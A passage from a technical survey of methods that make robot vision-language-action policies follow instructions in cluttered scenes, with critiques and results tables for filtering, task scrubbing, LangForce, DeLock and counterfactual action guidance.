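A spatula with confidences of 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula has $g=-0.3$ and a score of 0.42. A spoon with confidences of 0.8 as a spoon and 0.2 as a spatula has $g=0.6$ and a score of 1.28. Only the candidate with the highest score remains in the safe set as the target.

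CGVD then subtracts the safe pixels from the distractor pixels:

$$M=\text{dilate}(M_{\text{dist}})\setminus\text{dilate}(M_{\text{safe}}).$$

"Dilate" means to widen a mask by a margin. The margin around the safe objects is at least as wide as the one around the distractors. An inpainting model fills $M$ with plausible background. CGVD runs this model once, at the start, then blends the cleaned areas into each new camera image, with the robot's pixels on top.

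Song and colleagues tested CGVD in SimplerEnv with $\pi_0$ and GR00T, using 200 trials per condition and up to 18 distractors. The table shows how often $\pi_0$ put the spoon on the towel when the scene contained 18 objects that resemble it.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ alone | 43.0% |
| With CGVD | 77.5% |
| Flat average color instead of inpainted background | 56.5% |
| No check for mistaken targets | 65.0% |
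| No protection of the robot's pixels | 73.0% |

When the filter fills the gaps with a flat patch of color, performance drops by 21 points. Without the check for mistaken targets, CGVD sometimes painted out the real spoon.

Removing clutter can also lower success rates. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, the policies consistently did worse with CGVD than without it. Without CGVD, their success rose slightly when the scene had a moderate number of distractors. Song and colleagues suspect that these policies benefit from scenes as full as their training images, and that flaws in the inpainting sometimes distort the scene.

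CGVD takes 4.9 seconds to start, and each step then takes 421 milliseconds instead of 317. It cleans the image only once, so the result becomes wrong if a distractor moves. This may happen often, because Rasouli and colleagues found that policies frequently hit distractors in clutter.

### Training on filtered input

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, instead trained the policy on the filter's output. Their system, OBEYED-VLA, prepares each input as follows:

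1. A segmentation model outlines every object in the images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera.
2. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, lists the objects that the instruction involves, such as the ketchup and the bin.
3. The system prints a number on each outlined object in the fixed camera's image, and Qwen3-VL picks the numbers of the listed objects.
4. Qwen3-VL uses cutouts of these objects to find them in the wrist camera's image, where they may appear from unusual angles.
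5. A depth model estimates how far away everything is, and the policy receives depth maps that contain only the chosen objects.

The policy therefore receives shapes and distances but no colors or textures. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on 2,000 real demonstrations of putting one of eight groceries into a bin, with no other grocery on the table. The table below gives success rates in percent on a UR10e arm. In the middle column, the instruction identified the target as the left, middle or right of three objects.

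| Input to $\pi_0$ | Familiar objects in clutter | Left, middle or right | Unfamiliar objects in clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Chosen objects in color, selected separately for each camera | 71 | 37 | 57 |
| Chosen objects in color, matched between cameras | 83 | 70 | 70 |
| Chosen objects as depth, matched between cameras | 85 | 73 | 78 |

Hiding the other objects accounts for most of the improvement in cluttered scenes. Matching the two cameras matters most for left and right, and depth helps mainly with unfamiliar objects.

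The demonstrations put ordinary $\pi_0$ at a disadvantage. Each image shows only one grocery, so $\pi_0$ could learn the task without using the object's name. Training it on demonstrations with several groceries in view would make a stronger baseline. The 20% for $\pi_0$ in the middle column is below the 33% expected from picking one of the three objects at random, so it probably had trouble with the movements too.

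When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, OBEYED-VLA left the wrong object alone in about 95% of trials, compared with at most about 40% for the unfiltered policies. The filter had hidden the only object the policy could have picked up, so this result doesn't show that the policy understood the request.

One control cycle takes 0.78 seconds, compared with 0.15 for $\pi_0$ alone. Running the depth model in parallel shortens the cycle to 0.62 seconds. When the system also reuses Qwen3-VL's matches until the visible objects change, a whole trial takes 29.8 seconds instead of 26.5.

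*HSC-VLA* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) also trained on filtered images, but kept the colors and hid only what a vision-language model marked as irrelevant. On densely filled supermarket shelves, its two-armed robot averaged 86.7% success over three kinds of skill, compared with 34.3% for a fully fine-tuned $\pi_0$. On emptier shelves, the rates were 90.7% for HSC-VLA and 87.7% for $\pi_0$.

Editing images at run time works with an existing policy without further training, but the policy then receives images unlike those it learned from. Training on filtered images avoids this mismatch, but the policy then needs the filter at run time and may fail when the filter makes mistakes that weren't in the training images. Vo and colleagues noticed no mask errors in their uncluttered demonstrations, but in dense clutter the segmentation model sometimes merged neighboring objects, an error their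 policy hadn't trained on. Liu, Ning and colleagues ran their filter on cluttered demonstrations, so their training images probably contained some of its typical mistakes. None of these studies gave the same filtered images to a policy with and without retraining, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributes.

### Object vectors, soft masks and gaze

A policy can also do the filtering inside its network. *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) averages the image vectors for each object, leaving only seven object vectors. Some of these can represent distractors, so the policy still has to learn which ones matter. *SlotVLA* (2025) also filters the object vectors by relevance to the task and adds vectors for relations, such as the one between the gripper and an object.

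*DTP* (2026) deletes distracting image tokens while the policy runs. Song and colleagues object that the image encoder may mix information from similar objects before the tokens are deleted, so a spoon's tokens could still contain information about a fork.

*DIVA* weakens tokens instead of deleting them. A small network estimates the relevance $\alpha_i$ of each image patch, between 0 and 1, from the patch and the instruction. It multiplies the patch's vector by $\alpha_i$ before the main network processes it. In every layer after that, patches with $\alpha_i$ below 0.3 are scaled again by

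$$1-0.5\,(1-\alpha_i).$$

*DIVA* describes this as non-destructive because the factor never falls below 0.5, but that limit applies to each layer separately. For a patch with $\alpha_i=0.1$, the factor is 0.55. Apart from what the layers themselves add, only $0.55^{10}\approx 0.25\%$ of the original signal remains after ten layers, so in practice the method may come close to deleting the patch.

An extra term in the training loss keeps the average relevance near 0.4. Lowering this target to 0.2, and the threshold with it, reduced success on LIBERO from 98.0% to 96.0%, slightly below the baseline's 96.5%. Weakening too much of the image therefore lowers success more than removing distractors raises it.

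On LIBERO-Plus, DIVA scored 72.6%, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, on which it is built. The gain was largest under camera changes, from 56.4% to 62.4%, and was only 2.1 points under layout changes, which include added objects. On a real arm, with 25 trials per task and condition, DIVA completed more trials than OpenVLA-OFT in every condition with new distractors or a new tabletop.

DIVA learns relevance from the same demonstrations as the policy, without labels for the relevant objects. If a spurious cue predicts the action, giving that cue a high $\alpha_i$ can lower the training loss. The reported experiments include no crossed test that could show whether DIVA does this.

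Foveated policies receive a sharp image of one region and a coarser image of everything around it. In *Eye, Robot* (2025), a foveated robot eye kept tracking an emergency-stop button when someone added a yellow cup, while a version with uniform resolution divided its attention between the two. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) reports that first grasps among distractors succeeded more often with the robot eye than with a wrist camera. But the eye's gaze sometimes rested on a pencil pouch that had stood in roughly the same place throughout training, so a learned gaze may itself depend on a spurious cue.

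Reducing image detail outside the target area can also remove useful context. When *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* gave a VLA foveated images without otherwise changing it, success on LIBERO's Spatial suite fell from 85.9% to 78.5%.

### When the selector drops the plate

If the instruction is "put the cup next to the plate" and the selector returns only the cup, the filter removes the plate and the policy receives an image of a cup on an empty table. The policy can still grasp the cup, but the image no longer shows where to put it.

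Suppose that in the demonstrations, the plate's center was on average at the 50 cm mark, and people put the cup 15 cm to its left, which is on average at 35 cm. If the filter removes the plate from the image, the policy's best prediction is 35 cm. If the plate's center is actually at 35 cm, the cup should go to 20 cm, but the robot lowers it onto the middle of the plate. The filter has caused an instruction shortcut, even if the policy would have used the plate's real position in the unfiltered image.

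The three systems differ in how easily this can happen. OBEYED-VLA removes everything that Qwen3-VL doesn't select, so a single omission is enough. CGVD removes only what it detects under its distractor categories, so it would have to both fail to detect the plate as a plate and mistake it for a distractor such as a bowl. With BYOVLA, GPT-4o would have to list the plate as irrelevant. Measuring sensitivity then offers little protection, because a plate that matters for the task is likely to change the planned movement enough to exceed the threshold for removal. The plate might stay below that threshold at the first step, when the policy is only planning to reach for the cup.

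*TAG* (2026) reports that detectors often miss objects when the instruction is abstract, such as "clean the table", or when the objects are small, such as playing cards. *RobotSeg* (2025) shows that a general segmentation model can also miss part of the robot, confusing a black gripper with a background of similar color.

A mask that is correct at first can also become outdated. Liu, Ning and colleagues had a robot collect several bowls and place them together, with 50 trials per version. The robot succeeded in 40% of trials without a mask, 72% with a mask that the system kept updating, and only 10% with a mask computed once at the start. After objects had moved, the old mask no longer matched the scene and could hide things that had become relevant.

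To find these failures, a tester can save the filtered images and count how many show every object the task needs. In simulation, the tester can also rerun failed trials with the simulator's exact masks. If the policy then succeeds, the selector or the segmentation model probably caused the failure.

### Obstacles that nobody names

Instructions rarely mention what the arm must avoid. If a bottle stands between the cup and the plate, a filter that keeps only the named objects removes the bottle, and nothing in the policy's input then shows that the arm should go around it.

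Tests of these filters mostly leave out this problem. Hancock and colleagues chose distractors that did not affect the path the robot had to take. Song and colleagues report success rates but no collisions, and Vo and colleagues leave obstacle avoidance to future work. Success rates can hide the problem, because a trial may count as a success even if the robot hit something, as in the tests by Rasouli and colleagues.

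*MOSAIC* (Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2026) trains $\pi_{0.5}$ to predict separate masks for the target, the destination and the obstacles. The full system also uses depth for the target and destination, and trains the policy to attend to places where the robot might hit something. The table shows results in percent for simulated scenes with 6 to 15 distractors.

| Policy | Success | Success without collision | Trials with a collision |
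|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 52.7 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| With masks for target and destination | 52.7 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| With masks for obstacles too | 55.4 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Full MOSAIC | 57.8 | 41.3 | 44.8 |

Success rose by 5.1 points, but success without a collision rose by only 1.6, and collisions became more frequent. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because the new policy attempts more movements in tight spaces. At least with this training, giving a policy information about obstacles is not enough to make it avoid them.

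Obstacles can also be removed from the policy's input but kept for other parts of the system. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) paints distractors out before a world model predicts future images, then puts them back into the predictions, using depth to work out which objects are in front. A team using a VLA could similarly run a separate collision check on the unedited images. *StageCraft* (2026) has the robot move objects that are likely to make the policy fail, which also clears the robot's path.

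### Cues that remain after masking

A policy can still use the camera angle after objects are hidden, since the angle affects how every remaining object looks. In the example of the two bags, a filter could remove the tissue bag when someone asks for the snack bag, but the policy could still recognize the left camera and reach for the place where the tissue bag usually lay. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports that most new requests still failed even when the competing object was physically removed.

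An ordinary mask also leaves the target's own color visible. In Gerigk and colleagues' tests with purple and green cups, for example, the mask would have to keep the target cup. OBEYED-VLA's depth maps would hide the cup's color from the policy but not a cue in its shape, although Vo and colleagues did not run such a test.

The target's usual position is harder to deal with, because the policy can link it to the object's name without using the image. Filtering the images doesn't affect the direct pathway from the instruction to the action tokens, which seems to carry this link in $\pi_{0.5}$. Making the old place look empty is unlikely to be enough, because in Zhang and colleagues' tests $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ usually missed objects that had been moved far away, even when the old place was empty.

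## Training the policy to depend on the instruction

If each task in the demonstrations has its own camera angle, a policy can fit them by using either the camera angle or the instruction, and the ordinary training loss does not distinguish between the two. A team that cannot record new demonstrations or filter out the cue can still change the training to make the instruction easier for the network to use. Some methods add a loss term that favors the instruction or makes the cue unreliable. Others preserve the pretrained model's language ability, or teach the policy how words relate to movements before training it on the correlated data.

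### Training with and without the instruction

*LangForce* presents a method of the same name that trains two branches of a policy at once, one of which can't use the instruction. It relies on the fact that in many language models, each token can use only the tokens before it. LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called action queries, and passes only their vectors to the network that produces the actions. In the vision-only branch, the queries come after the image but before the instruction, so they contain information from the image alone. In the full branch, they come after both. The robot runs only the full branch, so the vision-only branch adds no computation there.

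The method is meant to reward actions that help explain the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,\ell)}{p(a\mid o)}=\log p(\ell\mid a,o)-\log p(\ell\mid o).$$

The left side measures how much more likely an action becomes once the policy knows the instruction, and the right side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the action is known. Suppose a scene has two equally common tasks and the action shows which one the robot is doing. Knowing the action raises the probability of the right instruction from 1/2 to 1, so the log-ratio is 1 bit. If the scene has only one task, both probabilities on the right are 1 and the log-ratio is 0. The ideal log-ratio therefore gives no reward in scenes with complete information collapse, where the image already determines the instruction.

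The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vision}}-\beta\big(\log p(\ell\mid o,q)-\text{sg}[\log p(\ell\mid o)]\big).$$

The first two terms are the flow-matching losses of the two branches, with $\lambda=0.3$. The vision-only loss updates only the action network, so that the vision-language model doesn't learn the shortcut from it. In the last term, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $q$ is the query vectors from the vision-only branch, which take the place of the action. Training treats what follows sg as a constant, which stops the model from raising the ratio by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image.

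This last term doesn't quite match the derivation. The vectors $q$ come from the vision-only branch, so they contain nothing about the instruction beyond what the image shows. Since the second part is constant, the term only trains the model to predict the instruction from the image and vectors computed from it. *LangForce* itself warns that predicting the instruction from the image can strengthen the shortcut.

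The method nevertheless raised success in SimplerEnv. The table shows average success rates over four tasks, all with the same 4-billion-parameter vision-language model.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.2% |
| Baseline, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| Action queries only | 57.5% |
| Two branches, no ratio term ($\beta=0$) | 61.3% |
| Ratio term, but no vision-only action loss ($\lambda=0$) | 63.3% |
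| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

Every part seems to contribute, but raising the weight $\beta$ to 0.3 lowered success to 61.6%. The most convincing comparison is between 57.5% and 66.5%. The baseline's 55.2% comes from earlier published results, and its scores on the four tasks are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests only 24 trials per task. If so, the 11.3-point gain over the baseline is between 2 and 2.5 standard errors.

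LangForce raised average success on the four LIBERO suites from 96.5% to 98.4%, and success on the Goal suite from 97.4% to 99.4%. On the 24 RoboCasa tasks, it raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. The RoboCasa gain was 10 points for objects that start on a placemat and 8 for objects that start on a tray, but zero for objects that start on a plate, where removing the instruction from training had lowered the baseline's success the most. LangForce may have helped where the baseline was neglecting the instruction, or improved the movements in general.

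On a real Franka arm, LangForce put the requested vegetable in a basket in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the baseline. In trials with a block color absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in 9 of 30, compared with 2 for the baseline. However, the vegetable demonstrations all took place in one scene, and the block demonstrations showed several colors at once. The scene therefore provided little information about the task, so the baseline had less opportunity to learn a shortcut. None of the experiments includes a crossed test, so they show better performance but don't establish a lower shortcut rate.

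### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues did use crossed tests for their method, task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier tries to predict the task from the average of the image tokens, before these mix with the instruction. The classifier learns in the usual way, but its gradient reaches the image layers with the sign reversed. If $\theta_v$ are the weights of those layers and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the update is

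$$\theta_v\leftarrow\theta_v-\eta\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}-w\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big).$$

The image layers learn to help predict the action while making the task harder to classify, and $w$ sets the balance between these goals. Similar adversarial training is common in computer vision, where it helps a model ignore which dataset an image came from. If the policy's vision-language model stays frozen, as in SmolVLA, the method adds a small trainable adapter to the image pathway. The adapter initially has no effect on the output.

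The next table shows the results for the pair of LIBERO tasks filmed from very different camera angles, in percent with standard deviations over three seeds. With ordinary training, no policy succeeded in more than 10% of the crossed trials. The last two columns are for a simpler method that penalizes attention to the image, which Gerigk and colleagues tested on four of the policies.

| Policy | Scrubbing: crossed success | Scrubbing: shortcut rate | Scrubbing: success on trained pairs | Attention penalty: crossed success | Attention penalty: shortcut rate |
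|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 73 ± 3 | 0 | 74 ± 4 | 67 ± 4 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 64 ± 9 | 0 | 66 ± 3 | 56 ± 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 64 ± 10 | 0 | 66 ± 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MiniVLA | 26 ± 13 | 0 | 44 ± 5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| $\pi_0$ | 48 ± 17 | 0 | 69 ± 7 | 3 ± 2 | 68 ± 31 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 28 ± 25 | 28 ± 46 | 45 ± 4 | 0 | 79 ± 10 |

For $\pi_0$, scrubbing raised crossed success from 0% to 48% and lowered the shortcut rate from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss on the trained pairs. It was less reliable for $\pi_{0.5}$. The policies from two of the three training runs largely stopped taking the shortcut, but the third still took it about 90% of the time. (The average shortcut rate of 28% across the three runs implies at most about 85%.) Success on the trained pairs also fell from 66% to 45%.

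The three SmolVLA versions improved even on the trained pairs, for example from 37% to 66% for SmolVLA-V1. Some of this gain could come from the adapter, which gives a frozen network new weights to train. Training with the adapter but without the reversed gradient would show how much of it does. The new weights don't explain the fall in $\pi_0$'s shortcut rate if its image encoder was already trainable.

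When background color was the cue in RoboTwin, scrubbing raised success in crossed trials from 0% to 62% for $\pi_0$ and from 5% to 86% for SmolVLA. But it lowered success on the trained pairs from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA-VLM and from 97% to 57% for $\pi_{0.5}$, which still took the shortcut in 39% of crossed trials. The classifier's label doesn't distinguish a spurious background from a visual detail that the arm needs, so scrubbing may disrupt both.

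The results on the real ALOHA robot were better. The next table gives percentages, with 40 crossed trials per policy.

| Cue | Policy | Crossed success, ordinary training | Crossed success, scrubbed | Shortcut rate, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup color | SmolVLA | 77.5 | 95.0 | 2.5 |
| | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Cup color and towel | SmolVLA | 47.5 | 92.5 | 0 |
| | SmolVLA-V1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

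SmolVLA-V1 had followed the cup and towel in every crossed trial, but now it followed the instruction in all of them. Success on the trained pairs changed by at most 5 points. Each result comes from one training run, so the table doesn't show how often training fails, as it did for one seed of $\pi_{0.5}$.

### Why the task remains readable after scrubbing

Despite its name, "scrubbing" leaves the cue in the image features. The classifier's accuracy falls to chance or below during training, but Gerigk and colleagues then trained new linear classifiers on the finished policy's features, and these could still identify the task.

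A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose one number in the image features is positive for the left camera and negative for the right, and the classifier learns this rule. The reversed gradient then pushes the image layers to flip the sign, which makes the classifier wrong more often than chance. The classifier learns the new rule, and the sign flips again. The sign always distinguishes the two cameras, but which sign goes with which camera keeps changing. The action expert faces the same problem if it relies on that number, whereas the words of the instruction keep their meaning. The sign stops flipping when training ends, so a new classifier can then learn the final rule.

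This suggests that the shortcut could return if someone later fine-tunes the policy on the same correlated data without scrubbing, because the cue would be stable again. Gerigk and colleagues did not test this.

### Penalizing attention to the image

The attention penalty adds to the training loss the average attention from action tokens to image tokens across all heads and layers. It needs no task labels. In every policy tested, it raised language share above 90%, where language share measures how strongly the instruction changes the planned action compared with the cue. The penalty worked nearly as well as scrubbing for the SmolVLA versions, but $\pi_0$ still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 79%.

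The blocking tests on $\pi_{0.5}$ showed that attention weights are a poor measure of how much an image patch influences the action. A patch with 1% of the attention contributes as much as one with 50% if its vector is 50 times as long. Image information can also reach the action tokens through the instruction tokens, so penalizing direct attention to a cue may not reduce its influence.

The result for $\pi_0$ also limits how well language share can guide adjustments to the scrubbing weight $w$ without crossed trials, a use that Gerigk and colleagues suggest. If a policy can have a language share above 90% and still take the shortcut most of the time, a high value doesn't show that training has worked.

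### Protecting the pretrained model

A policy can't follow an instruction if training has damaged its ability to connect words with objects. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are mostly noise for the vision-language model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) found that these gradients slow training and weaken the policy's response to language. In one example, $\pi_0$ was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash.

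Freezing the vision-language model avoids the damage, but its original features contain too little information for robot control, and policies trained this way scored 0%. Knowledge insulation instead trains the model to predict actions as tokens, alongside ordinary image and text tasks. At the same time, the action expert learns continuous actions from the model's features, but its gradient stops before it reaches the model.

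According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), this method avoids the loss of language-following ability seen in $\pi_0$, and the later policy $\pi_{0.6}$ uses it. $\pi_{0.5}$ used an earlier, two-stage version in which the model first learned from action tokens alone. Zhang and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ could still locate named objects after its general robot training, while $\pi_0$ could not, and the two-stage version may be the reason.

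However, better language ability doesn't prevent shortcuts. $\pi_{0.5}$ still relied on the camera shortcut in every crossed trial, and training on action tokens penalizes that shortcut no more than ordinary cloning does.

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, address the loss of language ability during fine-tuning on small datasets. Their method, DeLock, lets the image encoder change but penalizes it for moving away from its pretrained weights:

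$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}}+\lambda\lVert\theta_v-\theta_v^{\text{pre}}\rVert^2.$$

At run time, DeLock also compares the actions the policy predicts for the new instruction with those it predicts for the trained one, and exaggerates the difference. The next section covers this kind of guidance in general.

They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 80 or 100 demonstrations per task, then kept the scene the same and changed the instruction. In three tasks, the new instruction named a different object or color, such as "put red mug on plate" after training with the green mug. In the other four, it named a different position, such as the left cup instead of the right one, and one of these also changed the label on the target. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials per task.

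| Version | New object or color (60 trials) | New position (80 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Run-time guidance only | 18 | 0 |
| Penalty only | 50 | 0 |
| Frozen image encoder and guidance | 43 | 25 |
| Penalty and guidance | 55 | 51 |

The penalty alone is enough for most new objects and colors, but new positions also require the guidance. Guidance without the penalty also fails on new positions, presumably because the policy's predictions no longer differ enough between the two instructions. Limiting the encoder's changes works better than freezing it, perhaps because the encoder needs to adjust somewhat to the new scene.

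On the four real-robot tasks, DeLock succeeded in 63 of 80 trials, compared with 47 for a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on far more demonstrations. The demonstrations for a task such as picking the right cup always paired one instruction with one target, so these tests measure whether a policy can avoid choosing the target from the scene alone. They don't test reliance on cues such as the camera angle.

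### Learning movements from words alone

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) add a training stage without images, so the policy can't learn a visual shortcut there. They first measured the problem in a VLA trained on short movements such as "move upward to approach the target". With the matching image, the policy moved in the right general direction in 98 of 100 cases. With no image, the rate fell to 63%. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, it fell to 35%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the misleading image influenced the direction more than the words did.

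The image-free training data came from 9,560 recorded robot episodes, divided into short segments. A vision-language model proposed the boundaries and described each movement without mentioning the appearance of objects. After human checks, 33,116 segments remained. A 1-billion-parameter policy learned to predict the actions in each segment from its description and the robot's proprioception, before ordinary fine-tuning with images.

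As a control, Lin and colleagues trained the same policy on the same segments with the images restored. The table gives success rates in percent. MetaWorld is a simulated manipulation benchmark. The real-world tasks were pressing a button, shelving a book and placing a drink.

| Training before fine-tuning | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real xArm6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 |
| Segments with images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 |
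| Segments without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 |
| Both, mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 |

The difference is largest on the real robot, where training without images gave 49 successes in 60 trials, compared with 29 for training with images. All targets within a task shared one starting scene, so the fine-tuning data contained no scene shortcut and the robot needed the instruction to know which button, shelf position or grid cell to use.

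After the image-free stage, the policy moved in the right direction in 99% of cases without images, and in 95% when its proprioception came from an opposite movement. Lin and colleagues measured these rates before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the final policy would resist a misleading image. Fine-tuning on data in which each camera is used for a different task could still teach the policy a shortcut.

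Linking words directly to movements is also useful only for some words. "Left" should lead to a leftward movement, but a policy that links "butter" to a fixed movement has learned an instruction shortcut. The descriptions in this dataset mostly avoid this problem by describing the movement without naming the object.

### Separating the object from the skill

An object can be a spurious cue for what to do with it. Tsagkas and colleagues gave a real robot 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then asked it to rotate the banana and move the carrot. $\pi_{0.5}$ usually went to the right object but repeated the action demonstrated with it.

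Their own policy, w²VLA, receives the object and the skill as separate inputs. A frozen vision-language model compares the object's name with each image patch to produce a map of the target. One block of the policy uses this map, and a later block uses the name of the skill. The policy also receives more detailed image features, but half of the time, training hides all of them so that it can't depend on the object's appearance to choose the skill.

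A trial earned one point each for touching the right object, performing the right skill and completing the task. Over four pairs of skills, w²VLA scored 95.1% on the trained combinations and 91.7% on the swapped ones. $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 95.8% to 38.2%, and OTTER, a policy with a frozen vision-language model, fell from 93.8% to 30.6%. Touching the right object in every trial would earn 33.3%, so the two other policies almost never performed the requested skill on the swapped combinations.

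In one of the four set-ups, the score on swapped combinations fell from 94.4% to 58.3% without the random hiding, and to 55.6% when the skill came before the object. Each score comes from only about 12 trials, but the drops are large.

Because of this separation, the policy accepts only skills from a fixed list, so a planner such as Gemini has to translate ordinary requests into pairs of skill and object. The object map can also fail. LIBERO's "cream cheese" is a plain blue box that the vision-language model doesn't recognize, so w²VLA needed the simulator's object outlines there. Even with them, it did worse on standard LIBERO than $\pi_{0.5}$, which is about 60 times larger and was trained on much more robot data.

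### What each method requires

| Method | Main requirements | Closest test of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Action queries and two branches during training | None with a crossed cue |
| Task scrubbing | Task labels, trainable image layers or an adapter, a weight $w$ for each policy | Crossed camera, background, cup color and towel |
| Attention penalty | Access to attention weights during training | Crossed camera |
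| Knowledge insulation | Actions as tokens, usually in large-scale training | None with a crossed cue |
| DeLock | Pretrained weights, and the trained instruction at run time | New requests in trained scenes |
| Image-free training | Short movement segments with checked descriptions | Opposite movements, before fine-tuning |
| w²VLA | A new architecture, a fixed list of skills | Swapped skills and objects |

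The most awkward requirement of task scrubbing is choosing the weight $w$. Gerigk and colleagues chose it separately for each policy and simulated set-up, using the shortcut rate and crossed success of one seed, and arrived at values from 0.175 to 12. The simulated results are somewhat optimistic because they used the crossed tests both to choose the weights and to evaluate them. The ALOHA results are fairer in this respect, since both policies kept their weights from the LIBERO camera test.

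Choosing $w$ reliably requires crossed trials. A team that can set up crossed scenes for tuning could also record some demonstrations in them, which would weaken the correlation itself. Scrubbing is therefore most useful when running a few crossed trials is much easier than recording enough new demonstrations.

### From two tasks to many

All the scrubbing experiments used only two tasks, each with one value of the cue, so predicting the task from the image was the same as predicting the cue. But in a larger dataset where 40 tasks share four cameras equally, the camera supplies only 2 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify the task. A classifier would have to get the rest from other features, such as which objects are on the table. Scrubbing would then also disturb the features that the policy needs to find the ketchup or the bowl. This could cause larger losses on ordinary trials than those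 of $\pi_{0.5}$, though nobody appears to have measured it.

Training the classifier to predict the camera instead would preserve object features unless they also revealed the camera, but it requires knowing the cue in advance. In large collections with free-form instructions, someone also has to decide which instructions describe the same task before a classifier can be given task labels.

LangForce needs no task labels and has already been trained on large collections of real demonstrations, but its shortcut rate there has not been measured. A fair comparison would train both methods on the same few dozen tasks, with each group of tasks tied to one camera, and then test each instruction with the cameras from the other groups. It would also use several seeds and choose the weight on tasks that are not in the final test.

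## Strengthening the instruction at run time

A team that can't retrain its policy can still change how the policy computes each action. Some of the methods below give the instruction more influence on the action, and others move the gripper to the right object before the policy takes over. Unlike the filters that edit the camera images, these methods leave the policy's input alone.

### Counterfactual Action Guidance

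*When Vision Overrides Language* introduces Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which adapts a standard technique from image generators. CAG predicts one action chunk with the instruction and one without it, then amplifies the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\omega=1$, the result is the policy's ordinary output. Larger values give the instruction more influence.

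Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 cm toward the scene's usual object without an instruction, and 1 cm toward it with the instruction. With $\omega=2$, CAG gives $4+2(1-4)=-2$, so the gripper moves 2 cm away from the usual object.

CAG can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has. If the instruction only reduced the movement to 3.8 cm, $\omega$ would have to exceed 20 to reverse the arm's direction. That value would also magnify every other difference between the two predictions, and the formula does not keep the result within the movements the policy has learned. The paper found that too much guidance makes manipulation less accurate, and uses $\omega=1.5$ for most policies and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

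The prediction without the instruction can come from the same policy with its text removed, which requires no extra training, or from a second, vision-only policy trained on the same demonstrations. The vision-only policy should give a better reference, because removing the text can disrupt the original policy's movements, as it seems to do with $\pi_0$, and CAG would amplify part of that disruption.

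Image generators usually get predictions with and without the text from one network by leaving out the text at random during training. When $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained this way, its success on CF-Spatial fell from 24.4% to 3.7% even with guidance, because training without the text made the policy rely more on the scene.

### What CAG changes

The paper tested CAG on LIBERO-CF, its benchmark of new requests in familiar scenes. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the grounding rate rose from 30.8% to 40.5% when CAG used the same policy with the text removed, and to 46.3% when it used a vision-only policy. The table shows how often, in percent, each policy completed the requested task and the scene's usual task.

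| Policy | Requested: no CAG | Requested: same policy | Requested: vision-only policy | Usual: no CAG | Usual: same policy | Usual: vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 45.0 | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 60.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 13.8 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 39.3 | 42.6 | 31.1 |

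CAG is better at keeping a policy from doing the usual task than at getting it to do the requested one. When CAG used a vision-only policy, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the usual task 24.7 percentage points less often but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. OpenVLA-OFT completed the usual task 37.6 points less often and the requested task 1.7 points more often, which brought its success rate on the requested task to only 2.1%.

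On the real Franka arm, the team tested $\pi_{0.5}$ with a vision-only policy in six scenes. Each scene had one usual task and two alternatives, with ten trials per task. CAG raised successes from 94 to 125 out of 180, a gain of 17.2 percentage points, and raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points. It helped most when the instructions named different destinations for the same cup, raising successes from 9 to 20 out of 30.

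CAG helped less with position words. In the scene with three identical cups, the robot still wrongly took the middle cup in 12 of 20 trials, down from 15 without CAG. The paper reports a 16.6% gain in grounding for its two spatial scenes, but its trial counts show an increase only from 37 to 40 out of 60.

Recording a little more data can help as much as CAG. The team varied the number of demonstrations for four of the alternative tasks and ran ten trials of each.

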